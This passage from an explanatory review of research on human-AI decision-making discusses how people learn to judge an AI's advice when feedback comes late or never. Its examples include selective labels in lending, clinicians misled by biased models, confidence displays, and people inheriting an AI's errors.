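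These results complicate the idea that explanations become useful once people can learn, because an explanation can improve performance over time by teaching people the task without making them better at judging the AI. This learning could even make synergy harder to achieve, since people who adopt the AI's way of predicting prices will tend to share its mistakes.

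## Work in which the right answer comes late or never

Researchers can give feedback in an experiment because they already know the right answers. People at work often learn them late, or only for some of their decisions. For this reason, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment on financial decisions, gave participants no feedback. Many professionals likewise have to judge an AI from their experience of using it.

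A borrower can take years to default on a mortgage. By then the bank may have replaced its AI, so its loan officers would be learning about a system they no longer use. Late results also tend to follow many decisions, which makes it hard to tell which advice was at fault. Participants in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) faced this problem in a game where several AI advisers made recommendations at every decision point and players had to say afterwards when each had been wrong.

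Feedback can also be noisy. If a doctor treats a patient for both pneumonia and heart failure and the patient recovers, the recovery does not show which diagnosis was right.

### What a lender never sees

A lender sees repayment only for the loans it grants. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the loan officers follow the AI's advice every time.

| AI's advice | Would repay | Would default | What the lender learns |
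|---|---|---|---|
| Grant (700 people) | 630 | 70 | Every outcome |
| Refuse (300 people) | 180 | 120 | Nothing |

In the lender's records, the AI is right about 630 of 700 people, or 90%. Its actual accuracy is 75%, because it is right about only 120 of the 300 people it refuses. The other 180 would have repaid, but they never appear in the records. Loan officers who studied these records carefully would come to trust the AI too much, and more years of the same feedback would not correct this.

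Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it in bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have reoffended if released. It also cites evidence that testing credit models on approved applicants misstates the models' accuracy for all applicants. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

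The AI can be misled in the same way as the people. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), everyone the model accepts turns out well. Retraining the model on those cases alone pushes it towards the most extreme version of its rule, because none of them contradicts the rule.

Loan officers could learn something by overruling the AI, but this evidence is hard to interpret. Suppose the AI was wrong about 60% of the people it refused. If the officers grant 20 of the refused loans and 18 of the borrowers repay, the AI was wrong about 90% of this smaller group. The officers may have chosen applicants they had good reason to expect would repay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a decision-maker may have seen information that is missing from the data, which makes it harder to judge from selected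 outcomes whether an algorithm would do better.

The lender could avoid this problem by granting a random sample of the refused loans. If it granted 50, about 30 borrowers would repay and about 20 would default. The lender could then estimate the AI's error rate on refusals with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Learning which of the AI's explanations to distrust would take more loans. If the AI gave five different reasons for refusing people, 50 loans would provide only about ten outcomes for each reason.

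Some explanations may increase the errors that lenders cannot see. In the pilot study reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, participants who saw the outcome the AI predicted for a loan followed more of its wrong advice, largely because they followed more recommendations not to lend. The researchers could count these mistakes because they knew how every loan had turned out, but a bank would have no record of them.

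### Experiments with professionals

All 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis apparently came from laboratory or online experiments, so they provide little evidence about feedback that comes late or never. Experiments with professionals come somewhat closer to real work. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

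After two cases without AI, each clinician saw three cases with a reasonably accurate AI and three with a biased one. For example, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73% clinicians achieved without AI.

| | AI's prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
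|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not clearly reduce the harm from the biased models (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to 7.2 points). At face value, the figures imply that an AI without heatmaps would stop helping overall once about one in five of its predictions was biased in this way (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20). With heatmaps, the threshold would be about one in three, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

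This result counts against the hope that explanations expose bad reasoning, because the heatmaps for the age-biased model visibly highlighted bones instead of lungs. But clinicians had to work out that the model was using bone density to estimate age, which is much harder than noticing that a path goes through a wall. Those who worked it out would still have had to diagnose the patient themselves. Each clinician saw three biased cases, so they would probably have learned little about the pattern even with full feedback.

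The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons in which explanations also added little. The surgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heatmaps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

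Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), however, report a benefit from explanations in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They had expected one because an explanation lets people check a prediction against their own knowledge of the field. Such verification would not depend on feedback.

The two medical experiments with heatmaps used prepared cases with known answers. They show how professionals respond to an unfamiliar AI over a few cases, but they do not show what people learn from working with an AI for months and seeing some of the outcomes.

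### Telling people how accurate the AI is

If people can't learn an AI's track record from experience, someone could simply tell them. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several ways of doing this with 272 people, who predicted whether a person's income was above or below $80,000. The AI was right on 80% of the cases. One group worked without it, and another saw only its answers. The other three groups also saw one of the following:

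- a statement at the start that the AI was right 80% of the time
- the AI's confidence in each answer
- the AI's accuracy for people similar to the one in question, along with its overall accuracy.

The researchers got the last of these figures by training a second, simpler model to sort cases by whether the AI tended to get them right. Every participant did 10 practice cases and 40 scored ones, and learned after each whether they had been right. The experiment therefore shows what this information adds to feedback, but not whether it would work without feedback.

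The table gives average scores and the odds of following the AI's advice, relative to people who saw only its answers. The odds are calculated from the study's regression results, which adjust for age and practice scores.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Average score | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.33 |
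| Confidence in each answer | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.82 |

The general statement apparently made people follow right and wrong advice more often by about the same amount, without helping them tell one from the other. Information about the particular case roughly doubled the odds of following right advice and did not significantly change the odds of following wrong advice. People given this information scored slightly higher than both the AI and the group working alone, who averaged 78%.

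The evidence for higher scores is weaker than the evidence on reliance. Behzad and colleagues compared participants' scores with those of people working alone, whom they recruited separately. The group shown confidence scores and the group shown only answers differed by 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.7.

The extra information could also mislead. The researchers chose the AI's wrong answers so that in half of them, its confidence and its accuracy for similar people were high. For these answers, the odds of following the AI were 2.8 times as high with confidence scores as without, and 1.9 times as high with accuracy for similar people. When the figures were low, as they should be for a wrong answer, the odds with either kind of information were about 0.6 times those without it. People seem to have largely trusted the figures, so they got better at telling right answers from wrong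 ones only as far as the figures were informative.

### Confidence that points the wrong way

People may keep using confidence scores even when the scores are almost uninformative. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. The researchers don't mention giving any feedback.

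Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points where it was "miscalibrated". Everyone used the same AI, and Fregosi and colleagues applied these labels to its individual answers. They called an answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated AI would give some miscalibrated answers in this sense, since an AI that is right 80% of the time when highly confident is also confidently wrong 20% of the time.

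The result therefore shows that people follow confident advice, which helps when the advice is right. Of the 15 answers labelled high or low confidence, 8 had a suitable label (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one) and 7 did not. Participants relied on the labels even though they were barely better than chance. On the researchers' measure, the odds of giving up a right answer for a wrong one were about three times as high when the wrong advice came with high confidence as when it came with low confidence. The odds of rejecting right advice were more than ten times as high when its confidence was low as when it was high.

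Unlike people in the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, these participants apparently had no feedback from which they could learn that the labels were misleading. Every participant saw confidence labels, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without them.

### Practice at finding the AI's mistakes

Another idea is to let people look for an AI's mistakes before they rely on it. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), He, Bharos and Gadiraju tried this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right 80% of the time and highlighted the ten words that had most influenced each answer. Participants judged ten reviews, then eight, then another ten.

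Three of the four groups spent the middle eight reviews "debugging" the AI. They corrected its highlights, said whether its answer was right, and then saw what they had missed. The fourth group judged the same reviews in the usual way, without feedback.

Debugging did not help. In the three groups that did it, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When participants and the AI first disagreed, the share who switched to the AI's answer fell from 34% to 28%. When the AI was wrong, the share who kept their own right answers also fell slightly, from 64% to 61%, which suggests that they had not become better at spotting wrong advice.

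One likely reason is that the AI was right on only half of the debugging cases, the same problem as in the earlier tutorial by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju. The researchers chose this rate to encourage a critical attitude without revealing how accurate the AI was. But people were already too critical. Across all groups, they thought the AI had been right on about 5.8 of the first ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. The changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the four groups, so debugging may not have caused the decline.

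### Warnings and withheld answers

Telling people where the AI fails may work better than having them look for its failures. In Rieger, Schindler and colleagues' *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (2025), participants monitored and controlled a changing system with an AI's support. Those who were told in advance about a specific weakness of the AI outperformed those who were not, particularly when the AI made a mistake. This held in two experiments, the second more demanding than the first.

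The warning did not lower people's trust in the AI after they had used it. This suggests that their discrimination improved, with people becoming more careful in the right situations rather than simply more suspicious.

An AI can also show people where it is unreliable by withholding uncertain answers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians who were diagnosing the causes of respiratory failure. Withholding some predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones overall, but led clinicians to miss more diagnoses. When a prediction was withheld, they did not diagnose as they would have without an AI. The researchers suggest that the causes the AI did name came to mind more easily and so seemed more likely. Withholding predictions negatively affected clinicians who were new to AI, but not those who had used it before.

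The more promising of these substitutes give people information about a particular answer or kind of case. They can replace feedback to the person making the decision, but someone still has to collect reliable outcomes to produce that information. For example, a lender could show its officers the AI's accuracy "for similar applicants", but if it calculated the figure from the loans it had granted, the figure would look precise and still contain the error in the lender's records.

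### Learning from the AI's answers

Where nobody collects outcomes, people may treat the AI's answers as correct. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested what people learn from such answers. Its 300 participants, who had no medical training, looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and saw the true answer after each. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's prediction instead of the true answer, and took a final test in which they saw neither.

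The AI was right about 94% of the time, and participants knew this. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate model. Another group saw probabilities that the researchers had adjusted to match the AI's accuracy, so that more than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%. A third group saw only the AI's label, "blast" or "non-blast".

Calibration here concerns people's confidence in their own judgements, not their beliefs about the AI. At first, all three groups were far too confident. They classified about 70% of the cells correctly, but almost half the time they put the chance that a cell was a blast at 10% or less, or at 90% or more. After practising with the AI, only the group that saw the cautious probabilities had become better calibrated. Their calibration error, the average squared gap between their estimates and how often the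 cells were blasts, fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

The researchers describe the change with a simple model, shown here without a small term for bias towards one answer:

log-odds of the true frequency = α × log-odds of the person's estimate.

A perfectly calibrated person has an α of 1, and a lower α means their estimates are too extreme. In the group with the cautious AI, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. When someone with an α of 0.29 says there is a 90% chance that a cell is a blast, it is one about 65% of the time. With an α of 0.55, it is one about 77% of the time, so the person is still overconfident, but less so.

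The "miscalibrated" AI helped because its confidence was closer to what the learners' own ability justified. An AI that is right 94% of the time should usually report high confidence, but a novice who copies that confidence will be wrong too often to justify it. True answers have the same drawback because they amount to probabilities of 0% or 100%. The researchers cite earlier work in which outcome feedback also failed to improve calibration.

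But people with the cautious AI did not improve more than the other groups at telling the cells apart. Accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points in all three groups. Participants seem to have become less certain in general, without learning which cells they should be less certain about. No group continued to receive true answers during the second stage, so the study cannot show how much better or worse the AI's predictions worked than true answers would have.

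### Keeping an AI's mistakes

People can also learn to make an AI's errors by seeing its answers. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments on a much easier task. Participants looked at images of samples made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each showed a fictitious disease. Half had learned that a sample with more dark cells was positive, and the other half had learned that a sample with more light cells was positive. The simulated AI always misclassified one kind of sample, which had 40% of one colour and 60% of the other, and was right on every other kind.

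In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI's help misclassified on average 2.2 of the ten samples of this kind, compared with 0.7 for those working alone. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people, also tested participants after the AI was removed. The table shows how often they misclassified such samples.

| | With the AI | Afterwards, without it | People who had never used it |
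|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |

In the second experiment, people made about half as many errors once they worked alone, but still considerably more than people who had never had the AI. In the third, the fall was not statistically significant. The AI also affected how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put an average of 2.9 out of 5 of these samples in the category it had wrongly chosen for the 40/60 samples, compared with 2.2 for people who had never had it. In the third, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

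These participants could have verified every answer by looking at the sample. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used the AI noticed that it made mistakes, as did 81% of participants in the third. Doing the task alone first did not help either. In the third experiment, people who had misclassified only 7% of the 40/60 samples by themselves misclassified 37% when they then worked with the AI.

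Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have stopped examining the samples closely and been slow to start again, or may have learned a new rule from the AI. The spread to ambiguous samples fits the second explanation, though people who were not looking closely might also have repeated a familiar answer. Vicente and Matute write of long-term effects, but they tested people in the same session, so it is unclear how long the errors would last. They also describe no feedback in the main task. People who saw the right answers would probably have noticed quickly that the AI was wrong about every 40/60 sample.

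In both this study and the one on blood cells, people adopted a general way of judging from the AI. Copying its caution improved the novices' estimates because they had been overconfident, but copying its rule for 40/60 samples made people worse at a task they could already do. Without right answers, learners have little way of knowing whether copying the AI is helping or hurting them.

Explanations can cause a similar problem, which even outcome feedback may not solve. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, some participants received correct advice with incorrect explanations. They picked up faulty reasoning and understood the task less well after they stopped working with the AI. Seeing the right answer would not have warned them, because it would have matched the AI's advice, and each match could have made the bad explanation more believable.
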